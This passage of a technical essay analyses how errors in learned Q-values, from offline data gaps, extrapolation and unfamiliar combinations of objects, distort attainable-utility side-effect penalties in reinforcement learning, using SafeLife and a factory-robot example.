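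$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big[p(s'|s,a) - \hat{p}(s'|s,a)\big]\,\big[r + \gamma \hat{V}(s')\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,\bar{\epsilon}(s')$$

The first part is the error from this step, where the dataset gives the wrong probabilities for the next state. The second part is the error carried back from later steps. For the lift, suppose a working ride leads to a discounted value of 10 and a jam leads to 0. The true value of taking the lift is 9, but both rides in the dataset worked, so the estimate is 10 and the step contributes an error of −1. Some of this error carries back to every earlier step on a route through the lift.

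If the environment is deterministic, a single observation of each state-action pair is enough to remove the error, provided that the policy uses only pairs in the dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues base their remedy, a batch-constrained form of Q-learning, on this fact. The condition involves only transitions, so it applies to every reward function, but an agent with thirty auxiliary goals needs a dataset that contains the pairs each goal's policy would use. A dataset that covers every route to the crate store may contain none of the routes to the paint store, and the auxiliary values for painting will then be wrong even though those for crates are exact.

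### The Hopper experiments

To see how much this matters with neural networks, Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. They trained it with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a method for continuous actions such as the force applied at a joint. One network, the policy, proposes an action, and a second estimates its Q-value. Training shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates.

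In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent collected data by acting in the simulator, and an offline DDPG agent learned from that data without acting at all. They differed in how the first agent collected its data:

- *Final buffer.* The first agent trained for 1 million steps with heavy random noise added to its actions, and the offline agent then learned from everything it had recorded. The aim was a wide variety of states and actions.
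- *Concurrent.* Both agents trained side by side for 1 million steps. The first agent acted, with lighter noise, and both learned from the same growing store of its experience.
- *Imitation.* A fully trained agent acted as an expert and recorded 1 million steps.

In all three experiments, the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data. Fujimoto and colleagues also ran the offline agent's policy in the simulator to measure its actual returns. The agent's value estimates were unstable or diverged from those returns in every experiment.

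In the concurrent experiment, both agents used the same algorithm and trained on identical data, yet the offline agent performed far worse in every trial. The two agents started with different random networks, so they preferred different actions from the beginning. The acting agent tried the actions it overrated, and the results went into the data, but it had no reason to try actions that only the offline agent overrated. The acting agent's value estimates stayed stable throughout.

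Even with the varied data in the final buffer, the offline agent's estimates were highly unstable. The expert data in the imitation experiment made things worse. An expert rarely acts badly, so the dataset had almost no examples of what happens after a poor action. The offline agent soon drifted towards actions that the expert never took, its value estimates shot up, and it failed to learn the task. A very competent auxiliary agent could produce similarly narrow data, which would cover one good way to pursue the auxiliary goal thoroughly but include very little else.

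Hopper is a harsh test in one respect, because its actions are continuous and the dataset omits infinitely many of them, whereas a SafeLife agent has only nine actions. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that continuous actions contribute to the problem but point out that Hopper is tiny compared with real-world settings. They also tried a deep Q-learning agent with discretized actions, and its value estimates were still much less stable than those of their batch-constrained method.

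### Errors in training and errors in use

Missing data can cause errors in a Q-function in two ways. In the Hopper experiments, the training targets included value estimates for untried actions, which made the estimates for familiar steps inaccurate. Even when training doesn't introduce this error, a Q-function can produce a wrong value later, when it is applied to a state or action that its training data didn't cover.

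Offline reinforcement learning has mostly addressed the damage that extrapolation error does during training. According to *SMAC* (2026), a paper on moving agents from offline to online learning, most offline methods either keep the policy's actions close to those in the data, keep untried actions out of the training targets, or deliberately lower the values of untried actions. Conservative Q-learning does the last of these. Each approach is sensible when the agent will act on its own Q-values after training. If its actions stay close to those in the data, it will usually stay in familiar states too.

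The agent can still reach states that are missing from its training data. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) lists the main ways this can happen. The policy may take an untried action that leads to an unseen state. The episode may start in an unseen state, or chance may lead to one even though every action was familiar. The environment may also change after the data were collected.

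Corrupted targets probably affected SafeLife's frozen Q-network less than they affected the Hopper agents. Its own policy collected fresh data throughout auxiliary training, and PPO estimates the value of following that policy, so training did not involve searching for the highest value among untried actions. Errors would have arisen in the next phase, when the frozen network was used to evaluate states that the penalized policy reached but the auxiliary training data might not have covered. A Q-function saved from an old vase-handling job could have both problems if its designers had trained it offline, from logs.

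An example in Fujimoto and colleagues' appendix shows how a Q-function can be exactly right for every state and action in its data and still lead to bad choices. The environment has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_0$ and $a_1$. The best policy is to take $a_1$ in $s_0$, which earns a reward of 1 and leads to $s_1$, and then $a_0$ in $s_1$, which earns nothing and leads back to $s_0$. The dataset contains only these two steps. The learner uses a kernel method, which estimates an action's value in a new state from recorded uses of the same action in other states, weighted by how similar the states are. Its training targets use only recorded actions, so errors in the values of unrecorded actions don't affect them.

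At γ = 0.9, the learner correctly finds that $a_1$ in $s_0$ is worth 5.26 and $a_0$ in $s_1$ is worth 4.74. But it has only one example of $a_1$, so it also values $a_1$ at 5.26 in $s_1$. The correct value there is 4.26, because $a_1$ earns nothing in $s_1$ and leaves the agent where it is. The agent therefore picks $a_1$ everywhere. It collects at most one reward and then stays in $s_1$ forever, even though its dataset perfectly demonstrated the right behaviour.

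*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) found something similar in neural networks. Its experiment trained Q-networks on four standard robotics and maze datasets, using targets that contained only the recorded next action, and then looked for the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The actions in the datasets had an average size of 62% to 84% of the maximum possible. The actions with the highest estimated values averaged 95% to 99%, close to the limit of what the robot could do and beyond most of the data. The paper's explanation is that if the estimated value is rising at the edge of the data, it keeps rising beyond it. The comparison doesn't show how good those extreme actions were, but it does show that untried actions can get the highest estimates even when they are kept out of the targets.

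### What a network outputs far from its data

A neural network's output on inputs far from its training data depends on the network's design and on how those inputs are unusual. Research has produced two quite different accounts of this behavior.

The first applies to plain networks with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Training places the bends where they help fit the data, and bends beyond the data would not improve the fit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the outputs of very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent approach a straight line in any direction away from the origin. In their experiments with networks of other widths and depths, a straight line accounted for over 99% of the variation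 in the outputs along such directions, starting just outside the training data.

Xu and colleagues proved that straight-line extrapolation is correct when the target is itself a straight line and the training data cover every direction. But discounted values usually follow a curve. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 once, for reaching the paint store. At γ = 0.97, the value from $d$ steps away is $0.97^d$, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If the training data stop 20 steps from the store, the value there is 0.54 and is falling by about 0.017 per step. A network that continues in a straight line from that point will output about −0.12 at 60 steps. The correct value is 0.16, and it can't be negative at any distance because the only reward is positive.

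The error depends on the network's activation function. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to square numbers between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a ReLU network roughly follows the line $6x-9$, which gives 27 at $x=6$ instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, whereas the true square is 9 at the edge of the data and keeps rising. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU common in large language models. Each GELU unit goes flat in one direction, but a network combines units that face both ways, so its output can grow without limit on both sides, as it did in 14 of 15 GELU networks tested across several sizes.

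Designers can prevent unlimited growth in a network's output by adding a single layer normalization, an operation that rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard average and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that infinitely wide ReLU networks without layer normalization can produce arbitrarily large outputs on some inputs, and that including it once, anywhere in the network, limits the expected output. In their tests on ordinary networks with one input, networks without it continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data, while the output of networks with it soon levelled off.

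Limiting the output does not guarantee accuracy, though. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.97, the correct value is between 0 and about 33, and a designer could enforce that range by clipping the network's output. The network could still be wrong by nearly the whole range. In the experiment on robotics and maze datasets, layer normalization hardly changed which actions the networks rated highest.

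*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a second pattern, in which a network's outputs often drift towards a constant as its inputs become less familiar. The experiments covered image and text networks on eight datasets, with changes such as rotation, added noise and a switch from photographs to sketches. The constant was close to the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if it were used for every input. For a network trained with squared error, as Q-networks usually are, that output is the average of the training targets.

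Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how the network's layers process unfamiliar inputs. Training tunes each layer to the patterns in familiar inputs. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so the signal weakens as it passes from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In a trained network, these add up to something near the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

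They also made use of this drift towards the average. Some of their networks predicted the reward for naming each possible class of image, with +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess earns −3.5 on average, so a network whose predictions drift towards the average on a strange image will make the cautious choice and decline to answer. This depends on someone having designed the rewards so that the average favours caution, which is not the case for an auxiliary reward read off a SafeLife screen.

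Rocha and colleagues argue that both accounts are correct, but in different settings. Outputs grow linearly in networks with few inputs, an unrestricted output and no normalization. They drift towards a constant when the inputs are high-dimensional and something inside the network limits the signal, or when the outputs are probabilities, which are bounded. That bound can't fully explain the drift, because Kang and colleagues' reward-predicting networks had unrestricted outputs and still drifted.

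Another likely reason is that the two groups moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues made the input increasingly large. Kang and colleagues used changes such as rotating an image or redrawing it as a sketch, which leave the pixel values in roughly the same range, and their theoretical analysis also assumes that inputs have a limited size. Input size matters in a ReLU network without biases, for example, because doubling every number in the input exactly doubles the output, however many inputs the network has.

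On this view, SafeLife is closer to the second case, in which outputs drift towards a constant. Each cell of the grid holds one of a fixed set of objects, so an unfamiliar screen is a new arrangement of objects rather than a larger number. The frozen Q-network's typical mistake may therefore have been to give a very unusual situation an ordinary-looking value. A factory robot that measures distances, temperatures or the number of crates in a stack could also get absurd values from its Q-network, since a fire would produce temperatures well above anything in its logs. Rocha and colleagues consider drift towards a constant more dangerous in some ways, because an average-looking output arouses less suspicion than an absurd one.

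This is only an informed guess about SafeLife. Kang and colleagues trained on fixed labels, whereas a Q-network's targets change as it learns. They also found exceptions, including images altered to fool the network, and they say they can't yet specify exactly when the drift will occur.

An unseen input is not always a problem. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood* that many offline methods are too pessimistic about untried actions that lie between recorded ones or close to them. For example, a robot that has driven at 1 and 3 metres per second has probably learned a lot about driving at 2. Their method smooths the Q-function across such actions, and they report near-accurate values for them.

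### New combinations of familiar objects

It is easy to tell whether a speed lies between recorded speeds, but much harder to tell whether a situation made of many separate objects lies between recorded situations. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. Camels and green fields are both in the data, but never together, so the condition for correct extrapolation fails. Similarly, a robot may have seen vases in a lit hall and a dark hall without vases, but never vases in the dark.

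*State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (Duan, He and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly. An agent drives a car through a simulated roundabout with four other vehicles. During training, the other vehicles were either all cars or all bicycles, with equal probability, but during testing they were a mixture. The agent had therefore seen both kinds of vehicle, which differ in size, top speed and acceleration, but never together. Training covered only two of the 16 possible arrangements of cars and bicycles.

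Duan and colleagues trained a Q-function with conservative Q-learning and compared its predictions in mixed traffic with the returns the agent then collected. The predictions were unreliable. The Q-function gave mixed traffic much the same values as the traffic it was trained on, which they interpret as a sign of memorization. A drift towards the average value would look similar, and their plot from one environment is not enough to distinguish the two. In either case, the network's output did not indicate that the situation was new. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of untried actions, but this did not help because the state itself was new.

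A second test used StarCraft, a strategy game in which two teams of units fight each other. Duan and colleagues trained agents on teams of a single unit type and then tested them on random mixtures of three types. Performance fell by 33.3% in games with three units on each side and by 55.2% with five. These figures are weaker evidence about learned values because the algorithm, a multi-agent version of PPO, uses its value estimates only during training, so the policy network had to extrapolate in testing.

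Their main argument is that exploration can't solve the problem. If the training environment only ever generates all cars or all bicycles, an agent will never see a mixture, however much it explores or however long it drives. The usual advice for an agent that meets unfamiliar states, to explore more or collect more data, therefore doesn't help. AUP has the same limitation. Random exploration taught the gridworld agent about the stuck crate, but no amount of it in a single assembly hall will show a robot what it could attain after somebody joins that hall to the one next door.

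Designers can change the training environment, and adding mixed traffic to a roundabout simulator would be simple. Covering every combination of objects is harder. Twenty objects that may each be present or absent allow more than a million combinations, and the designers would have to know which objects matter. The SafeLife runs with an unlimited supply of levels give some grounds for optimism, although the frozen Q-network had been trained on the kinds of arrangement that appeared later.

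Duan and colleagues propose a diffusion model, a type of generative network, that imitates successful drives and takes the types of the surrounding vehicles as an extra input. It had almost half as many crashes in mixed traffic. It falls short as a remedy for auxiliary Q-functions because it predicts future states and actions but does not estimate values. An AUP agent would still need another way to work out how much an action changes what it could attain.

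Even rare visits to unfamiliar states can be costly. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that behaves almost perfectly after every history of observations and actions it has met in training, and arbitrarily after any other. They prove a limit on how much reward it can lose compared with the best policy. If its behaviour in familiar situations is perfect, the limit is

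$$\frac{d_{\text{unk}}\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $d_{\text{unk}}$ is the discounted share of time spent in unfamiliar situations and $V_{\max}$ is the highest value possible. With rewards that are never negative, an agent can't lose more than $V_{\max}$ in any case, so the guarantee is empty once $d_{\text{unk}}$ reaches 1 − γ. At SafeLife's γ of 0.97, that is 3% of the time. This is a worst case, and most agents would do better, but it shows how little a good record in familiar states can guarantee.

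Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that an agent should use a small number of abstract states, each grouping many situations that call for the same behaviour. Very few situations would then count as unfamiliar. The grouping for an auxiliary Q-function would also have to separate situations that differ in what the agent can attain. A robot that learns to treat all halls alike may successfully reuse its crate-stacking values in a new building, but if it also groups halls with a working crane and halls without one, its auxiliary values won't change when it pulls the lever.

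## How errors in value become errors in the penalty

An auxiliary Q-function can be badly wrong and still give the correct penalty, because the penalty uses only the difference between its values for the action and the no-op. If the network overestimates both values by the same amount, the errors cancel, but if it overestimates one and underestimates the other, the difference is off by the sum of the two errors.

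### The error in a difference

Take one auxiliary goal and write the learned value as the optimal value plus an error, $Q(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) + e(s,a)$. The error $e$ covers every way the estimate can miss the attainable utility, including missing data, too few updates and a weak auxiliary policy. Subtracting the value of the no-op gives

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing) = \underbrace{Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\varnothing)}_{D} + \underbrace{e(s,a) - e(s,\varnothing)}_{\delta}$$

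Here $D$ is the true difference and $\delta$ is the *differential error*. Whatever error the two values have in common is *shared error*, and it drops out of the subtraction. The correct penalty is $|D|$ and the learned penalty is $|D+\delta|$. Adding $\delta$ to a number can't change its absolute value by more than $|\delta|$, so

$$\big|\,|D+\delta| - |D|\,\big| \;\le\; |\delta| \;\le\; |e(s,a)| + |e(s,\varnothing)|$$

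Turner and colleagues sum the bound on the right over all the auxiliary goals in their proof that the learned penalty converges. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) derives the same kind of bound for a descendant of AUP that allows any numerical score in place of a Q-value. If each score differs from its ideal by at most some amount, the penalty is off by at most twice the sum of those amounts. Both results describe the worst case, in which the two errors have opposite signs.

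For example, suppose the auxiliary goal is to stack crates, and one of the robot's actions would damage the crane. The robot could still collect a discounted reward of 2 after that action, compared with 10 after doing nothing, so the correct penalty is 8. The table shows how different errors affect this penalty, and the last row replaces the destructive action with a harmless one.

| True values (action, no-op) | Estimates | Errors | Correct penalty | Learned penalty |
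|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 10 | 7, 15 | +5, +5 | 8 | 8 |
| 2, 10 | 6, 6 | +4, −4 | 8 | 0 |
| 10, 10 | 13, 8 | +3, −2 | 0 | 5 |

The first row has the largest errors in value and the only correct penalty, so a Q-network's average error poorly predicts how well it will work inside AUP. Training a Q-network usually minimizes the squared error of each value separately, which puts no special weight on getting the differences between values right.

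A weak auxiliary policy can also bring the penalty to zero, even with enough data. If the policy never learned to use the crane, like the policy that never used the goods lift, its estimate for the no-op is 2 instead of 10.

Errors can lower a penalty only to zero, so the most they can remove is the penalty the action should have incurred, which is large for a very destructive action. Errors that raise a penalty are limited only by the range of values the network can output. The absolute value also hides errors about whether an action increases or decreases the agent's ability to achieve an auxiliary goal. If the estimate for damaging the crane were 18, the learned penalty would still be 8, even though the network would be predicting that the damage greatly improves crate-stacking ability.

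An error in the no-op's value can make the penalty useless for a whole state. Suppose the network estimates the no-op at 6 instead of 10 but is correct about every other action. Each harmless action, with a value of 10, then incurs a penalty of 4, and so does damaging the crane, with a value of 2. The penalty no longer distinguishes the destructive action from the harmless ones.

### Small differences between large values

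Turner and colleagues show that adding a constant $b$ to an auxiliary reward raises every optimal Q-value by $b/(1-\gamma)$, so a constant reward error produces a shared error in value, which cancels in the penalty. At SafeLife's γ of 0.97, a reward that is 0.15 too high on every step raises every value by 5, as in the table's first row. This assumes that the rewards continue whatever the agent does. If one action ends the episode, the agent collects the extra 0.15 once after that action but on every later step after the no-op, and the same reward error becomes a differential error of almost 5.

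Even a network whose errors are mostly shared may not be accurate enough, because the differences between actions can be tiny compared with the values themselves. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) measured this for an agent trained with a form of deep Q-learning on the Atari game Seaquest. The average value of the states it visited was about 15, while the average gap between the best and second-best actions was about 0.04. A differential error of 0.3% of the state's value would be as large as that gap. They point out that small amounts of noise can reorder the actions and make the policy switch abruptly.

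Seaquest's gap is between the two best actions for winning the game, and the gap between an arbitrary action and the no-op on an auxiliary goal could be larger. But there is a reason to expect small differences in AUP too. In the SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues consider two states that the agent can certainly travel between, taking at most $k$ steps in either direction. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

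$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.97, this bound is 1 when the agent can undo the move in one step and 4.7 when either journey takes five steps. The values can be as high as 33. Turner and colleagues use the bound to show that AUP penalizes easily reversible actions only lightly, which is one of its attractions. But it also means a differential error of 1, or 3% of the highest possible value, is as large as the biggest correct penalty for a step the agent can undo in one move. The network must be fairly precise for the penalty to distinguish an ordinary step from a slightly harmful one, though it can be much less precise and still detect an irreversible disaster.

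One response is to have the network learn the differences separately. Wang and colleagues' dueling network does this by splitting its final layers into two streams. One stream outputs a single number $V(s)$ for the state, and the other outputs a number $A(s,a)$ for each action, called its *advantage*. The network combines them as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \text{average of } A(s,\cdot)$$

Putting this into the AUP penalty leaves $|A(s,a) - A(s,\varnothing)|$. Both Q-values include the same state stream, so any error in it cancels and has no direct effect on the penalty. Wang and colleagues tested the design in a small maze where they could calculate every Q-value exactly. It learned about as fast as an ordinary network with five actions, and did better when they added five or fifteen no-ops. They measured the total error in the Q-values, so the test does not show how accurate the differences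 between actions were.

Turner and colleagues suggest learning only the advantage over inaction, so that the network would not have to model the large value that AUP subtracts out. But this would not supply missing data. If the robot has never damaged a crane or anything like it, the network's estimate of how much worse damaging one is than doing nothing would still be a guess.

### Dividing by a wrong total

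The SafeLife penalty directly uses the difference between the Q-values of the action and the no-op, so any error they share cancels. The gridworld formula divides the penalty by SCALE, the total value of the no-op across the auxiliary goals, so the shared error still affects the result through the divisor.

With one auxiliary goal and true values of 2 and 10, the ratio is 8/10, or 0.8. If both estimates are 30 too high, at 32 and 40, the difference is still 8 but the ratio falls to 8/40, or 0.2. At the default λ of 0.67, the amount deducted for damaging the crane drops from 0.54 to 0.13. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so this drop could easily decide whether the damage is worthwhile.

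A shared underestimate can inflate the ratio. If both estimates are 5 too low, they are −3 and 5, and the ratio is 1.6. If both are 10 too low, the estimate for the no-op is zero and the ratio is undefined. If both are 12 too low, the estimates are −10 and −2, the ratio is −4, and subtracting λ times the ratio adds 2.7 to the agent's reward. A network that extrapolates in a straight line can output negative values like these even when the correct values are positive. A designer could prevent the bonus by clipping SCALE to a small positive minimum, but the penalty would be very large whenever the clipping took effect.

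The convergence proof rules all of this out by assumption. Turner and colleagues require SCALE to be strictly positive and consider only estimates whose error in SCALE is smaller than the lowest correct value of SCALE in any state. Nothing guarantees that the error is this small in states the agent has hardly visited.

Because SCALE is a sum, a bad estimate for one auxiliary goal also changes the weight on all the others. Suppose there are thirty goals, each with true values of 2 and 10. PENALTY is 240, SCALE is 300 and the ratio is 0.8. If one of the thirty Q-functions overrates both values by 150, the difference between them is still correct and PENALTY stays at 240. But SCALE rises to 450 and the ratio falls to 0.53, which cuts the penalty by a third.

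The scaled formula has an advantage when the error multiplies both values by the same factor instead of adding the same amount to both. If the network doubles both values, to 4 and 20, the ratio is still 0.8, while the unscaled penalty doubles to 16. A designer choosing between the formulas is therefore partly guessing whether the network's errors in new states will be closer to additive or multiplicative.

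Turner and colleagues also offer the option of setting SCALE to the penalty for some mild action. Their claim that adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards doesn't affect the scaled reward covers only this version, in which the constant cancels in both the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the mild action has a true value of 9, so SCALE is 1 and the ratio for damaging the crane is 8. Adding 30 to every value doesn't change the ratio. But the formula now divides by a small difference, which makes it very sensitive to differential error. If the estimate for the mild action is 9.5, the ratio doubles to 16, and if it is 10, SCALE is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

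Overman and Bayati leave out the scale term, as the SafeLife formula did. They can do so because their method adjusts λ while the agent is running.

### Why noise adds to the penalty

In AUP, a network's errors don't average out even if they are positive as often as negative, because the formula takes the absolute value first.

Suppose an action is harmless, so that $D = 0$, and the differential error follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The learned penalty is then $|\delta|$, which is never negative, and its expected value is

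$$\mathbb{E}|\delta| = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

Averaging over more auxiliary goals makes the unjustified penalty for a harmless action less variable but doesn't lower its mean. With one goal, the penalty has a mean of 0.8σ and a standard deviation of 0.6σ. With thirty goals whose errors are independent, the mean is still 0.8σ and the standard deviation falls to 0.11σ. The unscaled gridworld PENALTY sums over the goals instead of averaging, so thirty goals would bring its expected total to 24σ.

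A designer could reduce the bias by averaging the signed differences before taking the absolute value. With thirty independent errors, the expected penalty for a harmless action would fall to about 0.15σ. But an agent could then avoid the penalty for wrecking the crane by making itself better at painting. Taking the absolute value of each difference before averaging prevents this, but leaves the larger bias from noise.

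The bias is largest for harmless actions and almost disappears for actions with large effects. If σ is 4, the expected penalty for a harmless action is 3.2 instead of 0, while for damaging the crane it is 8.1 instead of 8. If σ is 8, the two expected penalties are 6.4 and 9.3. Noise therefore shrinks the gap between harmless and harmful actions, mostly by raising the penalty for the harmless ones. The higher average penalty doesn't always protect the crane, because some individual estimates will still put the destructive action close to the no-op.

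The no-op's penalty is zero however bad the estimates are, so noise penalizes the agent for doing anything else. Suppose σ is 1 in a SafeLife level where auxiliary values can reach 33. At the final λ of 0.1, the expected deduction is 0.08 per action. An agent that acts on every step would lose a discounted total of about 2.7 if the episode were long enough, which is more than the reward of 1 for entering the goal in Turner and colleagues' illustration of the game.

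When the network is frozen, its error for a given action in a given state is the same on every visit, so the noise doesn't average out over time. That error can keep the penalty high for a harmless action or low for a destructive one. The figure of 0.8σ is an average over many states and actions, and a penalized policy doesn't choose among those at random.

This bias alone can't explain why four or eight auxiliary functions did worse than one in SafeLife. The SafeLife formula averages over the functions, so if every network were equally noisy, the expected penalty for a harmless action would be the same with one function as with eight. Either some of the added networks were worse than the first, or something else hurt performance.

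### What the penalty becomes in an unseen state

These formulas predict the penalty in unseen states, given how the value estimates behave there. The predictions below are inferred from the formulas, and no AUP experiment seems to have measured the penalty in such states.

The simplest case is a table, where all the entries for an unvisited state still have their initial value. If that value is the same for every action, every difference is zero and so is every penalty. The agent then receives no penalty for damaging the crane, which is the largest possible underestimate. In the scaled formula, the ratio is also zero if the initial value is positive, and undefined if it is zero.

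A table that starts at zero causes a further problem on the agent's first visits to a state. When the agent tries an action, that action's entry becomes positive, but the no-op's entry stays at zero until the agent tries the no-op in that state. Until then, SCALE is zero, so the program would divide a positive penalty by zero. An agent that explores at random with five actions would need five visits on average to try the no-op once. This stage ends quickly in the small gridworlds, and a programmer can add a rule to handle it. The problem would matter much more in an environment where most states are new.

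When the robot knows a state but has never tried a particular action there, the penalty for that action depends on the table's initial values. Suppose the table has learned that the no-op is worth 10. If the table started at 0, the penalty for the untried action is 10, whether the action would damage the crane or have no effect. If the table started at 10, the penalty is zero in both cases. The programmer may have chosen the initial value without thinking about safety, but it determines whether AUP forbids every untried action or permits them all.

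Neural networks can also fail less obviously, by drifting towards a constant output on unfamiliar inputs. In an image experiment by Kang and colleagues, one network had a separate output for each action, and each output's constant was the average reward in the training examples where that action was taken. If a Q-network behaves similarly, each action's value would drift towards the average of that action's training targets. If these averages were 11 for the action and 9 for the no-op, the penalty in a sufficiently unfamiliar state would be 2 regardless of what the action does there.

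The figure of 2 may not even describe the action's usual effect, because each average comes only from the states where the auxiliary policy chose that action. If the policy tended to do nothing when it was far from any reward, the no-op's average would be low because of those states, and the difference between the averages would mostly reflect where the policy chose each action.

The penalty can also be misleading on the way to the constant. Suppose the network's output is a weighted mixture of the true value and the constant, with the weight on the constant rising as the state becomes stranger:

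| Weight on the constant | Penalty for damaging the crane | Penalty for a harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 0 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 |
| 80% | 0 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 2 | 2 |

At 80%, only the harmless action is penalized. The true difference for the harmful action is −8 and the difference between the constants is +2, so the estimate passes through zero as it moves from one to the other. Real networks may not drift this evenly, and Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning to future work. But even gradual drift doesn't guarantee that harmful actions will keep a larger penalty than harmless ones.

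In the remaining case, the network's errors vary from action to action more or less at random. If the errors for the action and the no-op are independent, each with standard deviation τ, the differential error has a standard deviation of 1.4τ and the expected penalty for a harmless action is 1.1τ. The penalty then favors doing nothing in new states, and favors it more strongly the less the network has been trained on similar states. If the errors are mostly shared, with a correlation of 0.9, the expected penalty falls to 0.36τ.

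Assuming that errors are independent across actions is probably too pessimistic for a network whose outputs share most of their layers, since an unfamiliar screen will disturb all the outputs together. How much of the error is shared is an empirical question. The same poor Q-network could make AUP miss almost all side effects in a new part of the factory, or penalize movement so heavily that the robot stays still, depending on how its errors are correlated across actions.

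### Odd goals and wrong values

A penalty can also be useless when the Q-function is perfectly accurate. In SafeLife, the encoder's output is the auxiliary reward by definition. If a fire fills the screen with something the encoder has never processed, and the encoder outputs 0.9, the auxiliary reward in that state is 0.9, even if that number means nothing to a person. A value error occurs only if the Q-network mispredicts how much of this reward the agent can collect.

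For example, suppose the encoder outputs 0.5 for every screen from an unfamiliar building. At γ = 0.97, every action there has an auxiliary value of about 16.7, as long as the agent stays in the building. A Q-network that outputs 16.7 for every action has no error, and the correct penalty for damaging the crane is zero because the auxiliary goal doesn't depend on the crane. Penalizing the damage would require a different auxiliary reward, and more training data for the Q-network wouldn't help.

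Random rewards can still be useful. They worked in the gridworlds because they differed from state to state, so losing access to some states usually changed how much reward the agent could collect. In the new building, the encoder's output must likewise vary between the situations that a destructive action would open up or close off.

The two problems can occur together, as Turner and colleagues suspect may have happened when a single-output encoder had to represent many levels. Comparing the auxiliary values with actual returns would reveal only the errors in value. To find out whether the goal is informative, an evaluator would have to damage something in the simulator, train one strong auxiliary agent from the damaged state and another from the intact state, and compare how much reward each can collect.

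## How the penalized policy reaches states the training missed

An error in the auxiliary values affects behaviour only if it changes which route the penalized policy takes. The penalized policy learns to collect task reward, so some of its possible routes lie outside the auxiliary training data, which came from a policy that learned to collect auxiliary reward.

Suppose the robot learned its auxiliary Q-function by moving crates from the store to the stacking area and stacking them with the help of a crane. The designers then have it build a second assembly line, keeping crate-stacking as the only auxiliary goal. The new task takes the robot to the steel store, the wiring behind the walls and the half-built frame of the line. Stacking crates never required any of these, and the frame didn't exist during auxiliary training.

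Random exploration would not have reached the missing states, because a half-built frame takes many correct actions in the right order. If part of it takes ten particular actions in a row and the robot has nine actions to choose from, as in SafeLife, a random sequence of ten gets it right about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Training on task reward can find such sequences one rewarded piece at a time.

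SafeLife has a similar structure. In the task that Turner and colleagues illustrate, the agent can enter the exit only when the level contains enough of the cells it is supposed to create. The auxiliary agent earned no task reward for creating these cells, so it probably saw few finished patterns and few open exits, whereas training led the penalized agent to both. An agent can also disrupt a moving pattern and create new arrangements just by walking past, because no cell comes to life or dies in the eight squares around it.

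### Crossing the edge of the data

The robot reaches states outside the training data in three stages. In the first, it carries steel along the main aisle, where the network has thousands of training examples and the penalty is about right.

At the edge of the training data, the robot takes an untried action in a familiar state. It has stood beside the crane many times but has never cut through the crane's main beam. Doing nothing has an auxiliary value of 14, which the network estimates well. Cutting the beam would reduce that value to 2. But everything else the robot has done beside the crane barely changed the value, so the network estimates 13.5 for cutting the beam. The learned penalty is therefore 0.5 instead of 12.

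After the cut, the robot is in a hall without a working crane, a state the training data doesn't cover. The network now has to extrapolate the values of both the no-op and the robot's next action, so the penalty could be far too low or far too high.

The crossing matters most because the stepwise inaction baseline, as Krakovna and colleagues explain, penalizes each transition only once. One step after the cut, the program compares the robot's next action with doing nothing in a hall where the crane is already broken. Both have a correct value of about 2, so the correct penalty is about zero. Even if the network became perfectly accurate at this point, the robot would not be penalized for the broken crane. At λ = 0.1, it has been penalized 0.05 for damage that should have brought a penalty of 1.2, and no later step makes up the difference.

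A baseline in which the robot had never acted would compare the broken crane with an intact one at every later step, and an accurate estimate at any of those steps would produce a penalty of 12. The stepwise baseline drops these repeated comparisons so that the agent has no incentive to undo its own work. The penalty for sudden, irreversible damage then depends on a single comparison, often at the very step that the training data don't cover.

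### Damage that arrives late

Delayed damage is an exception, because the step that starts it may not be the step that makes it irreversible, and most of the penalty can come at the later step. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a moving conveyor belt. Suppose an intact vase has an auxiliary value of 10 and a broken one 0, and the vase will fall off the belt a few steps later. The penalty for putting it there is small even with exact values, because the agent could still lift it off. If the agent then walks too far away to get back in time, that step incurs a penalty of about 10, because doing nothing would have kept the vase within reach.

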